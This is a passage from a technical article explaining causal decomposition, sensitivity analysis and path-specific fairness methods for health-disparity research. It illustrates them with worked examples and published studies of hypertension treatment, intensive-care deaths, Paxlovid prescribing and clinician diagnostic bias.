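These choices depend on the purpose. If a regulator ranked clinics by their unadjusted disparities, clinics might avoid patients with complicated illnesses. Jackson accepts that such a ranking may need to adjust for the illnesses patients already had.

Jackson and colleagues applied this approach to 79,898 visits by 25,287 patients with raised blood pressure in the Johns Hopkins primary-care system. After adjustment for age, sex and clinical condition, doctors started or strengthened treatment 1.9 percentage points less often for Black patients than for White patients. About six months later, 53% of Black patients and 48% of White patients still had uncontrolled blood pressure, a gap of 5.5 points before rounding (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 6.6).

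Removing the treatment disparity barely changed this gap. Even if every additional treatment had worked perfectly, treating another 1.9% of Black patients could have removed only about 1.9 of the 5.5 points. Treatment may still be important, but the finding suggests that this health system should look for the main cause elsewhere, perhaps in whether patients can afford their medicines or get follow-up appointments. The study counted only treatment changes within two weeks of a visit, so it would not have detected such problems.

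### The formula for direct, indirect and confounded effects

Jackson and VanderWeele's method estimates what would happen if a chosen condition changed. The "causal explanation formula" instead divides the whole gap among the three routes in the standard fairness model. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018) introduced it in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, and Plečko and Bareinboim later extended it.

The formula uses imagined outcomes. Y(B, W(A)) is the outcome a person would have if they belonged to group B but their mediators, W, stayed as they would be in group A. The gap between B and A is the sum of three parts:

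`direct = average of Y(B, W(A)) in A − average of Y(A, W(A)) in A`

`indirect = average of Y(B, W(B)) in A − average of Y(B, W(A)) in A`

`confounded = average of Y(B, W(B)) in B − average of Y(B, W(B)) in A`

"In A" and "in B" refer to the people whose outcomes the analyst averages. The direct part is how much sicker people in A would be if they faced B's direct disadvantage while their mediators stayed the same. The indirect part is the additional illness they would have if their mediators also took the values they would have in B. The confounded part is the difference that would remain after both changes, because people in B differ from people in A in ways that group membership did not cause.

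When the analyst adds the three parts, the imagined averages cancel. What remains is B's actual rate of illness minus A's actual rate.

In the 13-point version of the two-group example, the result depends on why B has worse housing. The third explanation in the table assumes, as before, that 300 of the 400 extra people in unstable housing in B are there because of discrimination and the other 100 because of family history.

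| | Family history | Discrimination | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's actual rate | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| A's rate with B's direct disadvantage | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| A's rate with B's mediators as well | 29% | 37% | 35% |
| B's actual rate | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Direct part | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Indirect part | 0 points | 8 points | 6 points |
| Confounded part | 8 points | 0 points | 2 points |

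Nobody can observe the two imagined rates in the middle. Under the assumptions of the standard fairness model, an analyst can calculate them from recorded data, where z stands for the confounders and w for the mediators:

`A's rate with B's direct disadvantage = sum over z and w of P(Y = 1 | B, z, w) × P(w | A, z) × P(z | A)`

`A's rate with B's mediators as well = sum over z and w of P(Y = 1 | B, z, w) × P(w | B, z) × P(z | A)`

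The product of the last two terms in the first formula is the share of A with each combination of z and w. That share is the same whether the analyst treats housing as a confounder or a mediator, so the direct part is also the same. Disagreements about how to classify a social condition therefore affect only how the formula divides the rest of the gap.

### When the parts depend on each other

The order of the steps matters if housing affects the two groups differently. Suppose the risk for people in B with unstable housing is 55% instead of 45%, which raises B's rate of illness to 43% and the gap to 19 points. Assume also that discrimination caused all the difference in housing. Changing the direct route first, as in the formula above, gives a direct part of 7 points and an indirect part of 12. Changing housing first gives a direct part of 11 points and an indirect part of 8.

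Both versions add up to 19, but they divide the total differently because unstable housing and belonging to B do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. A report that 7 points are "direct" is therefore incomplete unless it gives the order of the steps, and the analyst should test for such interactions.

Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. Plečko and Bareinboim describe an imaginary company that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, but 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. Averaged over all applicants, the direct effect of sex is zero, although the company discriminates in both age groups. Calculating the effect separately for each group reveals this.

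### Deaths in intensive care in Australia and Boston

Plečko, Secombe and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, used the three-part formula to study hospital deaths among intensive-care patients. Their Australian data covered 1,035,890 patients at 181 hospitals from 2018 to 2024, including 38,736 Indigenous patients. Their US data covered 38,844 White and African-American patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, 4,640 of them African-American.

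The researchers classed age, sex and, in Australia, socioeconomic status as confounders. The mediators included chronic illness, the severity of the patient's condition, the diagnosis and whether the admission was planned.

In Australia, 7.9% of Indigenous patients and 7.5% of other patients died. In Boston, the rates were 6.9% for African-American patients and 7.7% for White patients. The next table shows the majority group's death rate minus the minority group's, so a positive figure means that minority patients died at a lower rate.

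| Part of the gap | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | +1.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Indirect | −2.7 points | −1.3 points |
| Direct | +0.5 points | +1.0 points |
| Total | −0.4 points | +0.8 points |

The total gaps in Australia and Boston have opposite signs, but each of the three parts has the same sign in both places. An analyst might conclude from the totals alone that minority patients were at a disadvantage in Australia but not in Boston.

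Age explains most of the confounded part. Indigenous patients were on average 13.6 years younger than other Australian patients, and African-American patients were 6.3 years younger than White patients. Younger people are more likely to survive intensive care. In Australia, lower socioeconomic status partly offset this advantage.

The indirect part raised minority patients' risk of death because they arrived in worse health. In both countries they had more chronic illness or frailty, and fewer of their admissions were planned. They were also more likely than other patients to be in intensive care for a medical condition rather than after surgery, and medical admissions carry a higher risk of death. In Australia, medical conditions accounted for 69% of Indigenous admissions and 45% of other admissions.

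### Why minority patients appeared more likely to survive

The direct part is harder to explain. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, those from the minority group were more likely to survive. Plečko and colleagues doubted that biology explained this, because the pattern appeared in two populations with very different ancestry. It was also concentrated among medical admissions, whereas a biological advantage should probably help surgical patients too.

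They proposed instead that poor primary care lets treatable problems become emergencies, so more people from the minority group end up in intensive care, including some whose conditions are less dangerous than those of typical patients there.

This could make a disadvantaged group appear to be at lower risk. Suppose that in each of two towns, 100 people a year enter intensive care with illnesses that good primary care could not have prevented, and 20 of them die. In the town with poor primary care, another 100 people enter intensive care with complications that a family doctor could have prevented, and 5 of them die. That town has more deaths (25 compared with 20) but a lower death rate in intensive care (12.5% compared with 20%). The difference in death rates would appear in the indirect part if the hospital's records fully captured how mild the extra cases were, and in the direct part to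 the extent that they did not.

To test their idea, Plečko and colleagues compared the Australian admissions with population figures. After adjustment for age, Indigenous people were 182% more likely than other Australians to enter intensive care for a medical condition. They were 79% more likely to enter after emergency surgery but 14% less likely after planned surgery. This pattern is consistent with Indigenous people missing early treatment and then needing urgent care.

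The researchers then divided patients into 12 categories by age and type of admission. The survival advantage tended to be larger in categories where Indigenous people had a greater excess risk of admission, but the correlation was moderate (0.45, 95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.68).

Readmissions provided a further check. In both countries, minority patients who survived their hospital stay were more likely to return to intensive care. The categories with more excess readmissions also tended to have a larger survival advantage, with correlations of 0.74 in Australia and 0.81 in Boston. If minority patients were simply more resilient, one would not expect them to return more often. But the readmissions could also result from poor care after discharge or more disease in the community, so they don't establish that a lack of earlier primary care was the cause.

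Secombe, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Equity for Indigenous Australians in intensive care*, had already warned that there was "a complex story" behind similar death rates. They reported an Indigenous admission rate 1.2 times the expected rate. This is much lower than the newer figure for medical admissions, but it covers all types of admission.

### A map of excess admissions

Plečko and colleagues used their findings to build the Indigenous Intensive Care Equity Radar, a map of Australia that compares age-adjusted Indigenous and non-Indigenous admission rates in each area. An area is classed as moderate excess risk if the Indigenous rate is 10% to 50% higher, and extreme excess risk if it is more than 200% higher. In parts of the northern outback, Indigenous people were up to ten times as likely as others to enter intensive care.

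The map could help health officials decide where to investigate, but it does not measure access to primary care directly. A high ratio might instead reflect more chronic disease. The map could also miss areas where everyone has poor access to a doctor, because it compares two groups within the same area. Officials would need local data on clinic visits and illness before deciding that an area needs more doctors.

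### How well the explanation holds up

The researchers had no measure of social conditions for Boston, and for Australia they had only an index based on each patient's postcode. They argue that better social data would not remove the minority patients' survival advantage and might increase it. Minority patients are generally poorer, and poverty raises the risk of death, so a comparison between equally poor patients should favour the minority group even more.

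That argument may not hold for patients already in intensive care. The researchers' explanation implies that poor primary care brings milder cases into intensive care, which lowers the death rate there. If they had recorded access to primary care and compared patients with equal access, the apparent advantage might have shrunk or disappeared.

Classing socioeconomic status as a confounder is also debatable, since discrimination can affect where adults live and what they earn. Classing it as a mediator would not have changed the direct part, but in Australia it would probably have made the indirect part more harmful than −2.7 points and the confounded part more protective than +1.8 points.

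Age raises a similar problem. Being Indigenous may affect how old a person is when they become critically ill, although it does not change their date of birth. The researchers suggest that chronic illness and poor access to care bring minority patients into intensive care at younger ages. The "protective" effect of age may therefore partly reflect harm, and the researchers warn that whether an effect is positive or negative does not show whether a group suffers discrimination.

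Selection bias affects the entire analysis, because the data include only people who reached intensive care, and both group and severity of illness can affect who does. The tipping-over explanation is one example. Another is that some severely ill people in remote areas may die before they reach a hospital, which would also leave milder cases in intensive care. The higher Indigenous admission rate fits the first explanation better, but data on deaths outside intensive care would help distinguish the two. Selection could also distort the indirect and confounded parts, so none of the three figures describes the effect of group membership in the whole population.

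Selection is less of a problem for the Johns Hopkins question because the treatment decision came after patients entered the study. Jackson explains that an analyst can still estimate the effect of treatment among such patients if the other assumptions hold, but he leaves the effect of selection on the disparity itself to future work.

Another possibility is that the severity scores are less accurate for some groups. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that three common scores predicted too many deaths in every ethnic group in the US, especially among Black and Hispanic patients. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Black patients had 2% lower odds of death than White patients with the same severity score. These results support the US finding that minority patients survive more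 often than predicted from their records, but they do not explain whether the patients had milder illnesses or their test results were misinterpreted in the scoring.

Missing data on race add to the uncertainty about Boston. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* used the same hospital's database and found that 14.3% of patients had no recorded race or ethnicity. Of these patients, 14.1% died in intensive care, compared with 7.2% of all patients. The comparison of White and African-American patients excludes these patients, so the gap could change if their race were known.

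The direct part also matters when building a risk model from these records. A model with group as an input would give minority patients lower risk scores than other patients with the same test results. Those scores might be accurate in intensive care but too low in an emergency department, where doctors see patients before this selection happens. Leaving group out could instead make minority patients' scores too high. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* warns that overestimating Black patients' risk of death can put them at a disadvantage when hospitals ration care in a crisis, because patients whom doctors expect to die may get lower priority.

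## Estimating what unrecorded social conditions could change

In the 13-point version of the two-group example, equal housing would remove 8 points of the gap and leave 5. Those 5 points could come from worse medical care for group B, or from hunger, debt or some other condition that the hospital never recorded. More data on the same variables would not distinguish between these explanations. But an analyst can work out how strong an unrecorded condition would have to be to change the conclusion that medical care is responsible, and then judge whether such a condition is likely.

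### The omitted-variable formula

Suppose some patients often go without enough food, and nobody recorded it. If food insecurity raises everyone's risk by the same amount, leaving it out biases the comparison between people with the same housing by:

`bias = effect of the missing condition on risk × difference in its frequency between the groups`

If food insecurity raises the risk of illness by 20 percentage points and is 25 points more common in B at each level of housing, the bias is 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05, which equals the whole 5-point remainder.

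| | Food-insecure | Risk with enough food | Risk without enough food | Recorded rate of illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, stable housing | 10% | 18% | 38% | 20% |
| B, stable housing | 35% | 18% | 38% | 25% |
| A, unstable housing | 10% | 38% | 58% | 40% |
| B, unstable housing | 35% | 38% | 58% | 45% |

In this table, people with the same housing and access to food have the same risk in both groups. The hospital would have the same records if instead everyone had enough to eat but doctors gave group B worse care.

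Finding such a condition would not prove that group B had been treated fairly, because discrimination by employers could be why people in B are short of money for food.

Other combinations also produce 5 points, such as an effect of 10 points and a difference in frequency of 50 points. A single condition with an effect below 5 points could not, because the difference in frequency cannot exceed 100 points. Several weaker conditions could produce 5 points together. For example, five conditions that each raise risk by 10 points and are 10 points more common in B would contribute 1 point each if their effects are additive.

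An unrecorded condition can also hide part of a disparity. Suppose smoking raises risk by 20 percentage points and, among people with the same housing, is 10 points more common in group A. The bias is then −2 points, and the remaining disparity would be 7 points instead of 5 if both groups smoked at the same rate.

Trying different strengths for a hidden cause is called sensitivity analysis. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) traces it back at least to Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. Usually, the analyst assumes a strength, recalculates the effect, and increases the strength until the effect could be zero. Experts then judge whether a hidden cause that strong is plausible.

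### Comparing a missing condition with recorded ones

The experts can compare a missing condition with the recorded ones. Unstable housing raises risk by 20 points and is 40 points more common in B, so it contributes 8 points to the gap. An equally harmful missing condition would need to be only 25 points more common in B to explain the rest, and nobody could dismiss that possibility without evidence.

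However, the 25-point difference has to exist among people with the same housing, and surveys often report only the difference between whole groups. Suppose that in both groups, 20% of people with stable housing and 70% of those with unstable housing are food-insecure, and that the overall rates are 30% in A and 50% in B. Food insecurity would explain none of the 5 points, because it is equally common in A and B among people with the same housing.

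In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison in an audit of Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. They asked whether Black, White and Asian patients who would have died without the drug were equally likely to get it. Nobody can identify these patients directly, because once people take the drug, nobody can see what would have happened without it. The team therefore used records that predate the drug to estimate the risk of death.

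Sometimes the data can limit the answer without any assumption about hidden conditions. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of the 50 would have survived untreated, so doctors treated between 40 and 50 of the 90, or 44% to 56%. But death was rare among the COVID-19 outpatients, and doctors treated more people than would have died without treatment. The treated patients might have included all of those who would have died or none of them, so the data alone gave no useful limits.

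Byun and colleagues then assumed a limit, γ, on how much hidden conditions could matter:

`1/γ ≤ P(treated | would survive untreated, x) ÷ P(treated | would die untreated, x) ≤ γ`

Here x stands for the patient's recorded characteristics. If γ is 1, patients with the same records are equally likely to get the drug whether or not they would have died without it. When deaths are rare, the treatment rate among patients who would have died without the drug is roughly between 1/γ and γ times the observed rate.

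Suppose doctors treat 20% of one group and 25% of another. With γ = 1.11, the range is 18.0% to 22.2% for the first group and 22.5% to 27.8% for the second, so the second group is still better served. With γ = 1.12, the ranges overlap, and the auditor can no longer tell which group is better served.

The real audit used eligible outpatients from a US database with 7.1 million confirmed cases. The range for Black patients stayed below the range for White patients up to γ = 1.11 and below the range for Asian patients up to γ = 1.21. For comparison, diabetes, which raises the risk of severe COVID-19, changed a patient's chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. Byun and colleagues conclude that only a hidden condition more influential than diabetes could explain the disparities.

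This margin is small for Black and White patients. The benchmark, diabetes, is also a medical condition, and a social condition such as having no regular doctor could easily affect prescriptions more. If an unrecorded condition had an effect that strong, the data could no longer show that treatment was unequal, though treatment might still have been unequal.

The method also fails if, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the risk of death without the drug changed between the two periods. New variants and growing immunity changed that risk during the pandemic, so this is a serious concern for the Paxlovid result.

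### Bounds on direct, indirect and confounded effects

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) extends sensitivity analysis to the three parts of a gap in the standard fairness model. It allows for hidden common causes of group and outcome, of group and mediators, and of group and confounders. The analyst sets a limit, Γ, on the strength of these causes. Each part has a single value when Γ = 1, which means no hidden confounding, and a range of possible values when Γ is larger.

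In the two-group example, the direct part is 5 points. If hidden causes could shift it by up to 3 points either way, it would lie between 2 and 8 points, and group B would still be at a disadvantage. If they could shift it by 5 points, the range would include zero. When nobody knows how strong the hidden causes are, Schröder and colleagues recommend raising Γ until the range includes zero and reporting that value of Γ.

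They also trained a neural network to keep the worst case within the range small. The next table shows results, averaged over five runs, on artificial data in which group and outcome share a hidden cause. A fair model should have effects close to zero.

| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness requirement | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there are no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
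| Fair despite hidden causes of limited strength | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The second row shows the results when the researchers enforced fairness but ignored hidden causes. Most of the improvement was in the indirect effect. Allowing for hidden causes brought the direct effect close to zero as well. However, the researchers had created the hidden cause themselves and knew how strong it was. When they tested on real prison sentencing data, they had no known true effects to check the results against.

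The range is certain to contain the true effect only if Γ is large enough, which nobody can confirm from the data. The three hidden causes also all involve group, but an earlier illness that leads to both unstable housing and later illness is a hidden cause of a mediator and the outcome. An analyst could therefore choose a large Γ and still get the wrong range.

### When a model designed to be fair has hidden causes

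Kilbertus and colleagues studied counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group. A developer can try to achieve this by estimating how group membership affects each input, removing that effect, and training the model on what remains.

In one of their examples, a model predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades and admission test scores. Race may affect both inputs, and earlier grades may affect test scores. Suppose family income, which the data do not include, also affects both grades and test scores. The model's builder will then misjudge how much of a test score is due to earlier grades and how much to race, so the predictions may still depend on race. The same could happen with hospital data if unstable housing went unrecorded and affected both blood pressure and missed appointments.

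The researchers assume that each input is the sum of a part explained by other variables and a leftover part that follows a normal distribution. Hidden causes make the leftover parts of different inputs correlate. The analyst sets a maximum for this correlation, and the method finds the largest average squared change in predictions that switching everyone's race could produce within that limit.

In the law school data, this worst-case unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, stayed roughly level between about 0.1 and 0.9, then rose again. The pattern was similar in data from a survey of staff in Britain's National Health Service. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise came from a small error in their equations and the last from unstable calculations, so neither rise is reliable evidence of the effect of hidden causes.

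They also report that the fair model's unfairness was always lower than that of two ordinary models, one with race as an input and one without. But they measured the fair model's unfairness by how much its predictions changed when race changed, and the ordinary models' unfairness by how far their predictions were from the fair model's. The lower number is therefore weak evidence that the fair model would treat people more equally.

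The method can also miss hidden causes entirely. Schröder and colleagues point out that it covers those shared by two inputs, but not those shared by group and an input.

### Using two proxies for one hidden condition

Proximal methods are meant to correct for a hidden variable without a guess at its strength. They require two kinds of proxy for it, because adjusting for a single imperfect proxy removes only part of the bias.

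Suppose group B scores 10 points higher on average than group A on a hidden scale of hardship. Each point raises the risk of illness by 1 percentage point, and group has no other effect, so the gap in illness is 10 percentage points. A questionnaire measures hardship, but half the variation in its scores within each group is random error. An analyst who adjusts for the questionnaire as if it were accurate removes only 5 percentage points of the gap, and the other 5 look like a direct effect of group.

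Now suppose social workers also rate each patient's hardship, and their errors have nothing to do with the errors in the questionnaire. Random errors don't make the two measures agree, so the extent of their agreement reveals how much real information the questionnaire contains. The analyst calculates a corrected slope from differences between people in the same group:

`corrected slope = covariance of illness and rating ÷ covariance of questionnaire score and rating`

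`direct effect = gap in illness − corrected slope × gap in questionnaire score`

Covariance measures how much two variables rise and fall together. In this example, the ordinary adjustment uses a slope of 0.5, but the corrected slope is 1. The corrected slope gives the right direct effect, 10 − 1 × 10 = 0.

This works only if each proxy meets a further condition. The social workers' rating must be related to illness only through hardship. Visit counts, a common stand-in for access to care, would be a poor replacement for the rating when the outcome is a diagnosis, because visits lead to diagnoses. Group must affect the questionnaire only through hardship. If people in B distrust the hospital and understate their hardship by 3 points, the gap in scores shrinks to 7 and the method produces a false direct effect of 3 points.

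### Looking for clinicians' bias in UK Biobank

Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference*, applied a method of this kind to 502,411 participants in UK Biobank. They wanted to know whether characteristics such as sex, race or income affect a doctor's diagnosis when patients are equally ill. The hidden variable was the patient's true health, which is a mediator:

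`patient's characteristic → true health → diagnosis`

`patient's characteristic → diagnosis (possible bias)`

`survey answers ← true health → laboratory results`

One set of proxies contained participants' survey answers about pain, mood and sleep. A participant's sex or income may affect these answers directly, but the answers must not affect the diagnosis. The other set contained laboratory results and measurements such as blood pressure. Doctors may use these to make a diagnosis, but sex or income must affect them only through the participant's true health.

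The team first tried the method on partly artificial data with a known direct effect of 0.5. Its average estimates were 0.53 and 0.54 in two experiments, while ordinary regression with the proxies as inputs gave 1.10 and 1.39. However, the method's 95% confidence intervals were too narrow, and in further tests they contained the true effect in only 78% to 85% of runs.

The researchers then examined 102 combinations of a characteristic and a diagnosis. They had designed statistical tests to detect unsuitable proxies. When they used all the proxies, every combination they reported failed two of these tests, so they had a computer search for smaller sets that would pass. It found none for 68 combinations and at least one for the other 34. The table shows six of those 34. The last column gives the number of carefully chosen participants whose removal would bring the estimate to zero.

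| Patients | Diagnosis | Estimated direct effect, in percentage points | Participants with the diagnosis | Removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | Depression | +32 (± 5) | 6.0% | 958 |
| Women | Heart disease | −19 (± 6) | 10.7% | 368 |
| Black | Chronic kidney disease | +14 (± 3) | 5.0% | 511 |
| Obese | Osteoarthritis | +9 (± 2) | 18.0% | 1,355 |
| Asian | Osteoarthritis | −6 (± 3) | 18.0% | 218 |
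| Low income | Depression | +3 (± 2) | 6.0% | 190 |

Liu and colleagues note that the estimate for women fits earlier research on underdiagnosed heart disease. But some of the estimates are too large to believe. An effect of +32 points means that doctors would diagnose depression in at least 32% of participants if they treated them all as Asian, although only 6% have the diagnosis. The method assumes that effects are linear and additive, and it doesn't restrict the results to possible rates.

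The estimate for women and heart disease also depends heavily on which proxies are used. It was +40 points with all of them and −19 after the search. The first figure came from proxies that had failed the tests, so the change of sign doesn't refute the second. But the researchers chose the proxies and estimated the effects on the same data, which makes the tests easier to pass by luck. They recommend using separate data for the two steps and say they meant only to demonstrate the method.

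The result for kidney disease was the opposite of what was expected. When UK Biobank collected its data, many doctors still used a race-adjusted formula to estimate kidney function, which should have led to fewer diagnoses in Black patients.

Proxies that pass the tests may still miss important aspects of a patient's health. By the researchers' own measure, the proxies could account for at most two to five separate dimensions of health, depending on the combination. Participants also gave most of the information only once, when they joined, so their doctors may never have seen the laboratory results.

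Even a correct estimate might not measure clinicians' bias. The diagnoses came from hospital records, which left out visits to family doctors. If women with heart disease were less likely to reach a hospital, perhaps because they had trouble getting a referral or time off from caring for relatives, this would appear in the estimate as bias in diagnosis. The method separates the effect of true health from the effects of everything else, including social barriers that no proxy in the study measured.

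### What an auditor should ask to see

An auditor who receives one of these analyses needs more than its main estimate.

| Method | Ask to see |
|---|---|
| Omitted-variable formula | The assumed effect and frequency of each missing condition, with frequencies compared among people who are alike on the recorded variables |
| Audit of treatment with older records | Several benchmarks, at least one of them social, and evidence that the risk without treatment stayed the same |
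| Bounds on direct, indirect and confounded effects | Ranges for several values of Γ, the value at which each range first includes zero, and a list of hidden causes that the diagram leaves out |
| Counterfactual fairness with correlated inputs | The reasons for the chosen limit on correlation, and the same measure of unfairness for every model |
| Proximal methods | The reasons for each proxy, all test results including failures, estimates from data that played no part in choosing the proxies, and the effect of removing a few influential people |

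The auditor can also ask the hospital to measure the suspected condition in a small sample. In the two-group example, staff could ask 100 randomly chosen people with stable housing in each group whether they have enough to eat. If the true rates of food insecurity are 10% in A and 35% in B, the survey would measure the 25-point difference to within about 11 points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish it from zero. A second sample could cover people with unstable housing. The survey would not measure how much food insecurity raises the risk of illness. To estimate that, the hospital would need to follow the same people for a year or rely on studies from elsewhere.

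## Training a model to ignore chosen causal pathways

Once builders have estimated how group membership affects a health outcome, they can train a model to ignore the pathways they consider unfair. For example, they might prevent clinicians' overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in Black people from raising Black patients' scores in a model that predicts the illness. The training relies on the same causal diagram as the estimates, so a mistake in the diagram carries over into the model. Ignoring unfair pathways can also take help away from people whose illness has unfair causes.

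### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed counterfactual fairness as a strict rule. A person's prediction must stay the same even after every change that belonging to another group would have made to their inputs:

`P(score = s if in A | x, g) = P(score = s if in B | x, g), for every score s`

Here x and g are the person's actual inputs and group. The easiest way to satisfy the rule is to use only inputs that the person's group does not affect.

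A model can treat a group unfairly even if it doesn't use group membership as an input. "Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example in which aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge people of that race, even if its model doesn't use race. Adding race to a simple linear model solves the problem, because the model can then separate the two reasons for buying a red car.

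Health records contain few inputs that a patient's group, such as their race, could not have affected. Race does not change a patient's age, but it may affect their blood pressure, diagnoses, prescriptions and number of visits through the way other people treat them. In *A pipeline for enabling path-specific causal fairness in observational health data*, Kashyap, Matijevic and colleagues (2026) therefore consider it infeasible to restrict a clinical model to unaffected inputs.

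Kusner and colleagues had the same difficulty when they predicted law students' grades, because they believed that race and sex affected both of their inputs, earlier grades and test scores. They tried two substitutes: an estimate of each student's hidden "knowledge", and the part of each student's results that race and sex did not predict. The typical errors were 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the variables and 0.894 for one that left out only race and sex. The loss of accuracy was modest, but both substitutes depend on assumptions about what students' results would have been had they been of another race or sex. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments cannot generally confirm such assumptions.

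### Path-specific fairness

Path-specific fairness is less strict. Group may affect predictions along pathways that people judge fair, but not along the others. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, corrects the inputs that group has affected unfairly and bases the decision on the corrected values, which preserves more information about each individual than earlier methods did. *Causal Multi-level Fairness* instead corrects the prediction:

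`fair score = ordinary score − effect along the unfair pathways`

It also allows the protected characteristic to describe a place, such as a neighbourhood's socioeconomic status, as well as a person.

Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, look for the most accurate model that has no effect along the unfair pathways and keeps the effects found in the data along the other pathways. They illustrate this with additive models, in which each score is the sum of a part for group and a part for the mediator. The next table uses additive models for the 13-point version of the two-group example, assuming that discrimination caused all of the difference in housing.

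| Model | Scores in A (stable, unstable housing) | Scores in B (stable, unstable housing) | Gap in average score | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 20%, 40% | 25%, 45% | 13 points | 0.1998 |
| No direct effect | 22.5%, 42.5% | 22.5%, 42.5% | 8 points | 0.2004 |
| No direct or indirect effect | 30.5%, 30.5% | 30.5%, 30.5% | 0 points | 0.2120 |

Removing the direct effect closes 5 points of the gap and adds about 0.0006 to the error. Removing the indirect effect closes the other 8 points but adds about 0.0116, which is almost 12 times as much error per point. Plečko and Bareinboim use a ratio of this kind to compare pathways. The review *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) describes the same pattern. Removing direct effects often reduces accuracy only slightly, while removing indirect effects reduces it more because the mediators help predict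 the outcome.

Deleting group from the inputs would not produce the second model. A model that uses only housing gives scores of 21.7% and 43.8%, which exaggerate the effect of housing because badly housed people are more likely to be in B. The scores therefore still include part of the direct effect of group, and the gap in average scores is 8.8 points instead of 8.

### A general procedure for clinical records

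Kashyap and colleagues developed a procedure that model developers can use for many diseases without drawing a new causal diagram each time. It sorts the variables in every clinical dataset into the four categories of the standard fairness model. The group is race or gender, the outcome is a later diagnosis, and the mediators are the patient's clinical record. The confounders are other demographic details, any illnesses known at the start of a visit, and the number of visits per year, which stands in for unrecorded social conditions such as access to care and trust in doctors.

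The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a disease and a group difference that earlier research has documented.
2. Estimate the direct, indirect and confounded effects of group in the recorded diagnoses.
3. Train an ordinary model and estimate the same effects in its predictions.
4. Decide which effects to reduce, considering their size, how much larger they are in the model than in the data, and what research says about their causes.
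5. Train alternative models and compare their accuracy and remaining effects.

The estimates in the second and third steps can be unreliable even with a large dataset, because a clinical record can contain hundreds of variables. Kashyap and colleagues tested their method on simulated patients, for whom they knew the true effects. With 750 clinical variables and 100,000 patients, the average error was 32% of the true direct effect and 53% of the true indirect effect. Keeping only the 20% of variables that best predicted the outcome cut these errors to 11% and 18%. But with 1,250 variables, the same step raised the error from 10% to 32% for the direct effect and from 30% to 93% for the indirect effect.

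For the last step, the researchers compared several ways of training a fairer model. One adds a penalty to the quantity that the learning algorithm minimises:

`training loss = prediction error + λ × size of the chosen effects`

A larger λ makes the algorithm give up more accuracy to reduce the effects. The team tried values from 0.1 to 100.

Another method, causally fair resampling, estimates how group membership and clinical records would be distributed if the chosen pathway had no effect. The model then averages its predictions over that distribution.

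The simplest methods remove inputs. One version left out race and gender, and another removed the inputs that differed most between the groups. A third, greedy selection, chose inputs by weighing how well each predicted the disease against how much it differed between groups.

Two other methods did not take causal pathways into account. One made the inputs less informative about which group a patient belonged to, and its models ranked patients little better than chance for all four diseases. The other penalised violations of equalised odds, and its models had an AUROC below 0.5, worse than chance, for three of the four.

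### Four diseases

The data on heart attacks, lupus and type 2 diabetes came from a large urban medical centre with about 5.3 million patients. The schizophrenia data came from a database of 25 million Medicaid patients in 11 states. Each model predicted the disease among people already at risk, which for schizophrenia included people with a psychosis diagnosis. For the first three diseases, the team trained a general-purpose model, called a foundation model, on patient records and used it to summarise each patient's history as 768 numbers.

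| Disease | Groups compared | Direct effect in data | Direct effect in ordinary model | Size of indirect effect in data | Size of indirect effect in ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Men with women | +0.003 | +0.073 | 0.008 | 0.153 |
| Lupus | Men with women | −0.002 | −0.038 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Black with White patients | +0.014 | +0.033 | 0.005 | 0.059 |
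| Schizophrenia | Black with White patients | +0.018 | +0.120 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

A positive direct effect means that being male or Black raises the chance of a diagnosis in the data, or of a warning flag from the model. The table gives only the size of the indirect effects because Kashyap and colleagues are inconsistent about the direction. By their formula, a positive indirect effect means that records typical of women or White patients raise the risk. But in their tables, they add the direct and indirect effects to get the total, which is correct only if a positive indirect effect means the opposite. In their text, they use one interpretation for heart attacks and the other for diabetes.

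The direct effect for schizophrenia rose from 0.018 in the data to 0.120 in the model. Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the model may rely on race more than a clinician would. However, the two figures are on different scales, because the first is based on diagnoses and the second on the model's yes-or-no flags. The cut-off for a flag balances missed cases against false alarms, and it can flag far more people than ever get the disease. Suppose that 2% of White patients and 3% of Black patients get a diagnosis, and that the model flags 20% and 30%. The gap grows from 1 percentage point to 10, although the Black patients' rate is 1.5 times the White patients' rate in both cases. Comparing different models for the same disease is safer, because all of those figures are based on flags.

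| Disease | Training method | AUROC | Direct effect | Size of indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | Ordinary | 0.812 | +0.073 | 0.153 |
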